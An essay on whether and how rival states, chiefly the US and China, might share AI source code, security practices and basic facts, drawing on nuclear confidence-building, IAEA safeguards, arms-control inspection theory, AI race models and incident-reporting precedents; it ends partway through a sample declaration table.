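# Sharing AI source code and security practices with rival states: lessons from nuclear inspection and confidence-building

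## What sharing and inspection between rival states would involve

Some researchers and officials propose that rival states, above all the United States and China, tell each other certain facts about their most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), compare how they keep it safe, and let outsiders check part of what they have said. The proposals borrow from Cold War hotlines and notifications, the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the treaties under which American and Soviet teams counted each other's missiles.

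Suppose an American company and a Chinese company each have a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Each government would like to know whether the other country's company tests its model for the ability to write attack code before releasing it, and whether someone could steal the model. Neither government wants to reveal how its own company built its model in exchange for the answers. Both already keep such models from the other side. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a de facto licensing regime in which US officials use export controls to decide who may use which American model, and a Chinese move towards closing that country's most capable models to all but approved users.

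The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on AI, with a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Accusations of AI theft continued during the preparations (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

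Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained in public how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement is a promise without verification, the term arms-control specialists use for gathering and judging evidence that another party's statement or promise is true.

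### Four things a state might share

A call for "transparency" about AI can refer to basic facts, security practices, source code or model weights, and a rival could do very different things with each.

Basic facts include how much computing power a company used to train a model, which dangerous abilities its tests found, and who has to approve a release. A rival can use them to correct its guesses, but it cannot build anything from them. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, argue that the leading companies in both countries probably know the industry-level technical figures already, so publishing them would hardly shift the balance. Their argument is persuasive for industry-wide figures, but facts about a particular building are more sensitive. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists the locations of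 data centres among the facts that a state might have to disclose and might prefer to hide. He adds that states have accepted more sensitive disclosures, with nearly all of them revealing the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Security practices are the methods a developer uses to prevent theft, misuse, accidents and loss of control. The purpose of sharing them is to let a rival copy them, since an accident in one country may harm the other. But a safer system is often also more effective. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre note that publishing good methods for testing military AI could help an adversary field more reliable weapons. They leave open whether an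 adversary's dependable AI is more dangerous than its accident-prone AI. They suggest sharing how the testing bureaucracy works while withholding technical detail that would help an adversary run better tests.

Source code here means the human-written programs that train, test, run and guard an AI model. Engineers who read a rival's code could learn its training methods, avoid many failed experiments, and look for security flaws to exploit. They could not run the rival's model, because the code does not contain the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. To build a comparable model, they would still need the data, the chips and a training run of their own.

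Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without having to train it. The owner still has the original, so may not notice the theft. The thief can also alter the copy. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that further training can make a model less safe, and cite a developer who trained GPT-J, a model with public weights, on posts from the message board 4chan. Chinese companies have typically published their weights, as MacCarthy notes, so secrecy matters most for the closed models at the frontier.

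This ranking by danger has exceptions. A security document that describes the locks on a data centre could do more damage in the wrong hands than the training code of a model three years out of date.

### Three nuclear traditions

Confidence-building measures are the oldest of the traditions that directly concern rivals. They are usually voluntary steps, such as notifications or data exchanges, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capability. Their purpose was to prevent a war that neither side had chosen. In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their warships and established regular consultations between the two navies. Neither agreement required either country to give up weapons.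 A conference in Helsinki formalised the concept of confidence-building measures in 1975.

Such measures have a mixed record outside the Cold War. India and China had several for their disputed border, but their troops still fought there in 2020. In the CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements probably kept the death toll down, because both sides generally avoided firearms.

IAEA safeguards are a system of declarations, accounting and inspection for detecting diversion of nuclear material, so that a country can run reactors for electricity without its neighbours fearing that it is making a bomb. An international staff does the checking on behalf of all members. The agency, founded in 1957, cannot punish a state itself, but its board can refer one to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Safeguards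 verify a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and China are among the five members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that may keep theirs, and the system was not designed to reassure the two about each other's arsenals.

Bilateral arms-control inspection served rivals that both had nuclear weapons and intended to keep them. The START treaties reduced the number of long-range nuclear weapons on each side, and each side sent inspectors to count what the other had left. Under START I, inspectors made routine visits as well as short-notice visits to suspect sites. At certain facilities they stayed around the clock and examined every vehicle and container large enough to hold a treaty-limited item. New START, its successor from 2011, dropped the permanent presence and relied on periodic inspections and data exchanges. These arrangements depended on the political relationship.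 Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine.

Writers on AI often confuse confidence-building with verification. The proceedings edited by Shoker and colleagues list treaty verification among confidence-building measures, and name the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty with third-party verification. Wasil and colleagues, however, correctly report that the convention has no formal process for inspection or verification. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while a member, until defectors exposed the programme. The distinction matters because a notification helps two governments that are trying not to misread each other, but offers little protection against one that has decided to lie. An inspector can do something about lies only if there is a stated fact or an agreed limit to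 check against.

There are few limits on frontier AI. President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported. A US–China inspectorate modeled on START would currently have no ceiling to verify, but confidence-building measures do not require one.

The nuclear record still supports some optimism about inspection where a rule exists. Baker found that the strongest widely used system for each kind of nuclear treaty (non-proliferation, arms limitation and test bans) had no known major failure, while weaker predecessors missed serious violations. However, a violation that everyone missed would not appear in his sources.

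### The AI proposals since 2021

In a 2021 paper on military AI, Horowitz and Scharre suggested openness about testing and an agreement on incidents between autonomous craft, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement, as preliminary ideas for study. They proposed rules about behaviour because outsiders can see how an autonomous ship or aircraft behaves but not its programming, which makes a limit on the programming hard to verify.

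Two years later, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, held the workshop described in the proceedings by Shoker and colleagues. Its participants moved the discussion from weapons to general-purpose models, most of which belong to companies. They listed hotlines, incident sharing, marks identifying AI-made content, joint exercises in which testers attack a model, shared test sets, and "system cards". A system card is a developer's document describing a model's intended uses, its limitations and the results of testers' attacks on it. Outsiders can read it without access to the model. However, the participants noted that outsiders cannot easily verify it, and that an adversary may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do. They also considered less revealing options, such as publishing only the names of the officials who must approve a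 worrying capability. Two of the workshop's groups called the popular phrase "an IAEA for AI" a potentially problematic analogy.

Baker, writing in the same year, asked what it would take to verify a binding treaty, considering only the training of large models on specialised chips. He concluded that the foreseeable difficulties would be no greater than those nuclear negotiators had managed if engineers developed ways to check chips without exposing secrets, at an acceptable price, and governments built a limited system early, with powers they could extend. He also thought states would probably accept smaller sacrifices for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they worried about it less. Since then AI has reached the agenda of presidential summits, though the talks have so far concerned alerts and testing methods, which require little of states.

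Wasil and colleagues added chemical weapons, biological weapons and export controls to the comparison in 2024. In one of their cases, the United States rejected a proposed verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention out of concern for proprietary information. Inspections of AI companies could face the same objection.

Much of the technical work concerns hardware and cryptography. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) surveys this work, from Shavit's 2023 plan for monitoring the computing used in training to a 2025 design by Petrie and Aarne that combines taps on a data centre's network with tamper-resistant enclosures. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the most demanding proposal of that period. Under their plan, Washington and Beijing would lead a group of countries that limits the size of training runs and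 stops dangerous research.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines what rivals could safely do together without such a treaty. It covers verification mechanisms, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations, and considers the risks that cooperation might advance a rival's capabilities, expose sensitive information, or let one partner tamper with a jointly built system.

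In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by twelve Chinese and Western authors (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. According to the paper, these mechanisms vary in maturity, and practical arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. The Safe AI Forum also organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens to the Pugwash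 conferences of Cold War scientists.

This literature says little about sharing source code. Horowitz and Scharre's approach does not depend on it, a developer can publish a system card without releasing code, and Baker focuses on chips. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. That may be true for some claims, but the caution of Shih and colleagues better reflects the state of the field as a whole.

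Two domestic arrangements, one existing and one proposed, involve deeper access, but neither extends it to foreign rivals. The analyst Poe Zhao describes both in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Chinese regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. Dario Amodei, the head of the US developer Anthropic, has proposed an independent evaluator inside each laboratory with the same access as an employee.

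Whether inspectors need the code depends on what the parties have promised. One of Baker's sample rules would halt training once a model's offensive cyber abilities reach a set level, which testers could measure from the model's answers. Another would require developers to use particular measures against unintended behaviour when training any model used in autonomous weapons. The model's answers alone would not establish whether a developer had done so, so an inspector would want training records or the code.

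### The order of the tasks

Negotiators have to begin with the question each side wants answered, because it determines the minimum a rival needs to see. States or developers then make declarations, which are formal statements that others may later check. Without them, inspectors have nothing to compare with what they find. The two sides can exchange security practices in the meantime, since that requires no inspectors.

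The weights and code have to be secured before any foreign visitor arrives, because each visit and each new piece of equipment gives spies an opportunity. It makes sense to set up an inspectorate, whose staff check declarations and report on them, only after this is done. The same applies to deciding who employs the staff and what they may demand.

Nuclear negotiators left the hardest sites for later. The IAEA's remit grew from research reactors to all the nuclear facilities in a state, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker draws on this sequence when he advises starting with a limited system. By the same logic, source code inspection should come late in the process and under strict conditions, if the agreement calls for it at all. Inspectors would still have to establish that the model they examined is the one in use, because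 a company could show them a well-guarded model with tidy code and supply a different one to its customers or its country's army.

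## Deciding what a rival may see

States often arm against each other when an agreement to hold back would leave both better off. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove it is complying can let the other side inspect. The paper argues that states often refuse because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to do damage. This problem applies to AI companies' source code as well as to missile factories.

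### Seeing enough, but not too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to know whether it is doing so. The second state can rely on its own spies and satellites, or the first can open itself to inspection, which makes cheating easier to detect. An agreement has to meet two requirements, transparency and security. Transparency requires that detection be likely enough to deter cheating. Security requires that the inspecting state not learn so much that attacking, or building weapons against the weaknesses it has found, would serve it better than keeping the agreement. If transparency requires more access than security permits, no agreement is possible. Similar results hold when both states can arm, as the United States and China can.

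If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides in the model could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. They may fail to agree because inspection can also expose other secrets kept in the same place as what the inspectors want to see.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, yet it still obstructed inspectors. The office that concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who questioned its staff about weapons would have learned how to reach him. At the time, the United States was helping his opponents, and the CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. Outsiders could misread an AI company in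 the same way, because a company that refuses to show its training code may be hiding a dangerous experiment or only the methods that put it ahead of its competitors.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft were harder to monitor, because a factory making commercial planes could soon make bombers. Limiting them would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want inspectors to discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Frontier AI is more like aircraft than battleships. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the same chips can serve a chatbot or a weapons laboratory.

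The superpowers found a way to inspect each other when they negotiated the Intermediate Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round, it proposed intrusive inspections of only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles also made there. The Americans knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged that they would detect enough.

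Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The INF case is the most persuasive of the three because the same two governments failed with one method of inspection and succeeded with another. But Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power between the rounds, and Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were using secrecy to hide incompetence.

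### An invented example

The trade-off is easier to follow with numbers. The ones below are invented.

Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each side. Inspectors work at a depth *d*, from 0 (no access) to 1 (complete access), and catch cheating with probability *d*. A cheat gains 6 if nobody notices and loses 9 if caught. On average, cheating therefore brings

6(1 − *d*) − 9*d* = 6 − 15*d*

which is negative only when *d* is above 0.4. Inspection has to go deeper than that to deter cheating.

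Inspection also exposes secrets. Suppose the harm to the inspected side at depth *d* is 20*d*², so that each further increase in depth does more harm than the last. The agreement is worth having as long as 20*d*² is less than 10, which is true up to a depth of about 0.71. Any depth between 0.4 and 0.71 will do, but the parties would be wise to stay near 0.4, where the harm is little more than 3.2.

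If the secrets are more valuable and the loss from exposure is 80*d*², the agreement is worthwhile only up to a depth of about 0.35. At 0.4 the loss is 12.8, more than the agreement's total benefit, so no depth of inspection satisfies both requirements.

A method that reveals less at the same depth can make some depths workable again. If a device like the INF sensor halved the exposure, to 40*d*², the agreement would be worthwhile up to a depth of 0.5, and any depth between 0.4 and 0.5 would work. A cut of slightly more than 22 per cent would be enough.

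The parties could also reduce the depth of inspection they need. If the penalty for being caught were 14 instead of 9, inspection would deter cheating at any depth above 0.3, leaving a narrow workable range from 0.3 to 0.35 even with the more valuable secrets. Alternatively, if spies and satellites already caught 30 per cent of cheating, inspectors working independently of them would need a depth of only about 0.14 to bring the total to 40 per cent, and the loss from exposure would be about 1.6.

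In Coe and Vaynman's own model, the upper limit is the point at which the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement, rather than the result of subtracting lost secrets from the agreement's value. A secret therefore matters most when the rival could act on it quickly.

Both versions apply only if there is a rule to enforce. Frontier AI has so few limits that no minimum depth of inspection applies for now, and each government can judge a disclosure by what it would gain and lose. Several theorists have examined one possible gain, whether two rivals who knew each other's progress would race less recklessly.

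### Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, since precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so when *e* is 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability decides most races and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

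They compared three situations: the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
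| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this state, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the task was. It less accurately describes companies that now release models regularly and can compare them with their competitors' models.

The more relevant comparison is between the last two columns, whose ranking changes down the table. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When everyone's capability is known, the leader skimps on safety whenever the second team is close behind. Both dangers shrink as skill comes to matter more, but a close second team remains more likely than every team being weak. Full information is therefore riskier at the top of the table,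 though it is safer at the bottom, where enmity is moderate and skimping on safety can win the race.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the best score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

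where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead is worth. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, and a 99 per cent chance when *m* is 50. Learning about a rival then has two effects. Some states discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut corners. The second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once *m* passes 6. Below that it is safer.

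They also find that a race grows more dangerous the more the eventual loser's precautions matter. The United States and China are closer to this case than to one in which only the winner can cause a disaster, because both already use advanced models and either could have an accident.

Their historical examples fit the model, though they are too few to test it. In the 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues class this as a race under private information because the Soviet leadership never backed up its claims. The episode is a good argument for checking declarations. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, showed everyone the Soviet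 Union's progress, and the United States responded by speeding up a satellite programme it had given low priority.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes how sharing safety methods could also backfire. In its model, two states learn more about a technology over time. In each period, either state can use the technology or wait until it understands the technology better. It can also choose a more powerful version, which improves its chance of winning the race but makes a disaster that harms both states more likely. Making a given version safer reduces the danger of using it, but may tempt a state to use a version that it would otherwise have considered too risky. Economists call this risk compensation, as when drivers speed up because they are wearing seat belts.

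Once the technology is safe enough, the result reverses, and every further improvement reduces the total danger. This happens at a lower level of safety when the two states are more hostile. Shared safety research is therefore most likely to backfire between moderate rivals whose technology is still very unsafe. In this model, however, hostility itself never reduces the risk of disaster and often raises it.

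In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, whether a close race is more dangerous also depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the trailing state is. If hostility is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it has a strong motive to gamble, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. If hostility is moderate, or the trailing state is too weak to win even by cutting corners, the danger rises when it catches up.

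A leader may even have reason to share some of its discoveries with a rival. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology, much as states without nuclear weapons receive help with nuclear energy under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Shared knowledge can sustain this bargain when money cannot, because a leader that paid its rival to stay out would stop paying once it was far enough ahead, whereas a rival that keeps learning can resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. The bargain can survive imperfect monitoring, but when the rewards for winning are high, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

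None of these results is based on measurements of AI development, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify. A government should worry much more about revealing its progress if it believes a lead of a few months would settle the contest than if it expects several countries to have similar AI models for years. In both models of information, the racers learn each other's capability. An American company reveals very little about its capability by telling China who must approve a release, but a great deal by publishing the test scores of an unreleased model.

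### Four risks of working together

The race models treat information as a single quantity, but negotiators have to decide about particular projects. Bucknall and colleagues propose four risks to check before rivals work together on AI safety:

1. The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general.
2. It could help the rival's capabilities more than one's own.
3. It could expose secrets about other strategic technology. To estimate what AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to know where that infrastructure is weak.
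4. It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, such as planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research against these risks. Verification methods fare well, because checking a developer's claim, such as how much computing power it used, need not teach anyone to build a better model. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty similarly let members fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The fourth risk still applies, since a partner might build a flaw into the verification tool and use it to fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws.

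Shared protocols, meaning written procedures and standards such as a common definition of an AI incident, are also relatively safe to share because they mostly record what all the parties already know. States can still skew the standard-setting process to favour their own industries.

Shared infrastructure is a harder case because researchers could use a jointly owned computing cluster to study safety or to train a dangerous model. Testing software is less of a problem, and government institutes in Britain and Singapore have already released theirs.

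Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, vary the most in how risky they are to share. Two rivals could compare tests for false or biased answers without much danger. Tests of a model's ability to attack computer networks may contain sensitive knowledge, and a developer who wants that ability could use them to measure its progress. Testers also use special techniques to get the best performance from a model. One early technique, telling a model to "think step by step", improved answers on many tasks and later became part of how some models normally work. A rival could use newer techniques of this kind to improve its own models.

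The assessment relies on expert judgement. Bucknall and colleagues did not weigh the benefits of each area, so a project could pass all four checks and still be of little use. They also consider joint research, which does not settle which parts of its finished work one country should show another.

### From organisation charts to weights

The same four risks can help to grade what a government or company might disclose. The table lists these disclosures roughly from least to most sensitive. The order is a judgement that a negotiator could dispute, especially in the middle.

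| Item | What a rival could gain | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation charts and release rules | Targets for recruitment or deception, if they name individuals | Share offices and procedures, without most names |
| Test methods for ordinary faults | Better tests for its own models | Share |
| General security standards | Better protection for its own models | Share |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | A more accurate view of the race | Share broad conclusions, after release where possible |
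| Dangerous-capability questions and techniques for drawing out performance | Expert knowledge and a measure of its own progress | Withhold, or let a trusted third party hold them |
| Details of the locks, networks and software that guard a model | A plan for breaking in | Withhold |
| Training code and data recipes | Methods it can use in every later model | Show selected parts under guard, only if a promise depends on them |
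| Weights of a closed model | The model itself | Do not hand over |

Security practices appear twice because sharing a general method carries different risks from sharing the details of a particular installation. Bucknall and colleagues say that a company's specific measures for protecting model weights must stay confidential, but that rivals might agree on common standards. In the early 1960s, the United States similarly shared basic designs for permissive action links, the coded locks on its nuclear weapons. These designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

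The bottom two items could swap places, depending on the rival. Stolen weights save a rival from having to do the training run itself, which helps most if it is short of advanced chips, as US export controls are meant to keep China. A rival with plenty of chips might prefer the training code, because a better training method stays useful after a copied model has fallen behind, which happens soon.

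An item's place also depends on how the owner shows it. An expert who reads fifty lines of code in a guarded room learns less than one who takes home the whole program. In the invented example, this restriction reduces 80*d*² to 40*d*². Managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that hide secrets, applies the same idea.

### What open weights have already given away

The bottom row of the table does not apply to many Chinese models, because their developers have already published the weights. An American laboratory can download one of these models, run it on its own computers, test it for dangerous abilities and examine its internal numbers without asking permission. A Chinese laboratory that wants to study a closed American model can only send it questions, if the company allows that, and may be accused of distillation if it trains a model on the answers.

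In Coe and Vaynman's terms, an open-weight release lets rivals monitor a model unilaterally, as satellites let them monitor missile silos. An inspector would add little to their ability to check claims about what the released model can do. The release also makes some of the developer's progress public, and in the race models such disclosure is either calming or dangerous, depending on how decisive the race is.

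Publishing a model's weights leaves much hidden. The weights need not come with the training code, the data or a record of failed experiments. They also don't show who approved the release, which tests the developer ran before it, or whether the developer altered the model after a bad result. A company can publish one model and keep a stronger one for itself or its government. The American testers may therefore know very little about the developer, even though they know a great deal about one of its models.

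This makes a like-for-like exchange uneven. If each side offered access to the weights of its best public model, the Chinese developer would give up nothing new and the American developer would give up its most valuable property. Exchanging training code would be more even, but would expose both sides' methods to theft. Release procedures and test methods look like a better place to begin, since the weights reveal little about either and both sides still have something to offer.

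Open weights also change which security practices are worth discussing. Advice on preventing the theft of weights is useless for a model that anyone can download, and the developer cannot recall the copies if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. A rival would therefore want to know which tests the developer runs before publishing the weights, and who can stop the release.

The asymmetry may not last. MacCarthy describes a Chinese move towards closing the country's most capable models, which suggests that the two sides' positions on such models are converging. If that continues, American testers will lose the access they now get without giving anything in return, and each government will have similar secrets to protect and similar reasons to ask for access.

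## Declaring basic facts and reporting incidents

A government willing to show a rival its release rules and general test methods still has to decide how and when to send them. It could send a declaration on a fixed date each year and a warning whenever something goes wrong. Nuclear rivals have exchanged both for decades, often with no inspectors to check them, and have kept some of their reporting promises far better than others.

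### What nuclear rivals told each other

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to notify the other at once of two kinds of event that could create a risk of nuclear war: an unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and unidentified objects on its missile-warning screens. Each also promised advance notice of missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction.

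The agreement set no deadline in hours, and the country with the problem alone judged whether the danger was great enough to report. On 9 November 1979 a training program made American warning computers display a massive Soviet attack. The press reported the false alarm, and within days the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter to protest. In September 1983 Soviet satellites signalled five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false, and outsiders learned of the incident only in the 1990s. Either government could argue that it owed the other no notice because its officers had caught the error before it created a risk of war.

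Later arrangements left less to judgement. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, which opened in Washington and Moscow the following year. Their staff work around the clock and exchange written messages in fixed formats. Under an agreement of 31 May 1988, the centres announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. Each side's satellites and radars detect the other's launches, so it soon discovers a false or missing notice.

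Launch notices have outlasted much other arms control. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would continue to announce launches under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it fired the Oreshnik, a new shorter-range missile, at Ukraine. The Kremlin said it had warned Washington 30 minutes beforehand, though it did not consider itself obliged to. The 1988 agreement requires much earlier notice for the launches it covers, but half an hour was enough to help American crews interpret what they saw.

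A notice can also arrive in time but not reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia weeks ahead about a research rocket that it launched on 25 January 1995. The message never got to the Russian radar crews, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Every 1 January since 1992, their diplomats have swapped lists of the sites it covers, with coordinates. They did so even in January 2026, eight months after the two countries fired missiles at each other. Nobody inspects the sites, and the lists are secret. Analysts reported that each country left a uranium enrichment plant off its first list, yet the exchange continued. The agreement gives both sides some reason to be honest, because a state that hides a facility loses the agreement's protection for it.

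India and Pakistan have done worse at reporting accidents. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. India publicly acknowledged the error two days later, after Pakistan had announced the missile's arrival and demanded an explanation. A separate agreement requires each country to announce ballistic missile tests at least three days ahead, but it does not cover cruise missiles, and advance notice is impossible for an accidental launch.

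Members of the Biological Weapons Convention also exchange yearly reports. Since 1987, these have been due each April and have covered high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual disease outbreaks and, since the 1990s, vaccine plants. For most of that time, fewer than half of the members filed one. A state that files late or not at all faces no penalty. The Soviet Union's reports left out its weapons programme, and Russia did not admit to the programme in a report until 1992.

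Launch notices have advantages over these biological returns because the recipient knows when a notice is due, can see whether it was true, and needs it that day to avoid a false alarm. The officials who receive a biological return usually cannot check it and have no urgent use for it. A yearly declaration about AI would be closer to the biological return, since satellites cannot observe a company testing its model. An incident warning would be closer to the 1971 promise, and would have the same weakness over who decides what counts as an incident.

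### The measures on the workshop's list

The 2023 workshop that Shoker and colleagues recorded considered which measures of this kind might suit AI, beginning with hotlines. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the People's Liberation Army refused to take a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Some researchers thought the Chinese military saw hotlines as giving the United States licence to act more boldly. Another pointed out that individual officers do not want to bring bad news to their superiors. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A new hotline for AI could also go unanswered in a crisis.

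AI makes incidents harder to report because the caller may not know whether a person or a program caused the event, and the person who answers may be unable to tell whether the caller is real. The participants expected fake video callers who could hold a conversation. A channel would therefore need a way to prove who is speaking, which is easier with a cryptographically signed written message than with a telephone call.

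Incident sharing is routine in aviation and health care. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but in 2023 they consisted mostly of press stories. The participants wanted a similar collection for international security that emphasised unusual vulnerabilities and behaviour developers had not expected. They could not settle which behaviours would count as an incident, why a company would report one, or how anyone could ensure accuracy while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. They did distinguish a new dangerous ability, such as designing a biological agent, from large-scale misuse of an existing one, such as a disinformation campaign. They suggested modelling the institution on computer emergency response teams, the national offices that already collect and pass on reports of cyberattacks.

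System cards often describe the base model, before the developer has trained it to behave safely, while outsiders can usually access only the later version. This is a problem between rivals because a foreign tester who gets a different result cannot tell whether the card was wrong or the model has changed. For military systems, the participants also wanted cards to cover operators who trust the machine too much, so that outsiders could better understand an accident.

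Marks that identify AI-made content are easy to remove. Rewording can strip them from text, and ordinary image compression can strip some from pictures. They are more useful where the sender wants others to recognise the content. The workshop suggested that a government could mark its diplomatic material even if no other government did.

In joint exercises, testers from several countries attack a model together, or officials talk through an imagined crisis. Locked Shields, a NATO cyber exercise, drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. Those countries were allies and partners, though, and the workshop warned that even a simulation is hard to arrange where trust is low. Such exercises may be easier to hold at unofficial meetings of former officials and scholars.

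Developers could also share datasets of requests that models should refuse, along with the accompanying tests. US arms-export rules restrict some technical information about weapons, so many laboratories test with information the rules do not control. The participants thought it better to try this sharing early, while the datasets hold only public facts, than to wait until models contribute to biochemical discoveries.

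### A declaration on one page

The sample declaration below gives a rival the basic facts in one place, which none of these measures does. The developer and figures are invented. A government would sign the declaration, as states do with their declarations to the IAEA, so that the other side has one authority to question.

| Entry | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Period | The year to 31 December. The entry on sites has changed since last year. |
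| Responsible body | The Ministry of Technology receives incident reports from the company. The company's release board approves each frontier model. |
| Large training sites | Three sites above 100 megawatts, two in the northern region and one on the coast. A fourth opens next year. |
| Models covered | All frontier models, including those that only company staff use. |
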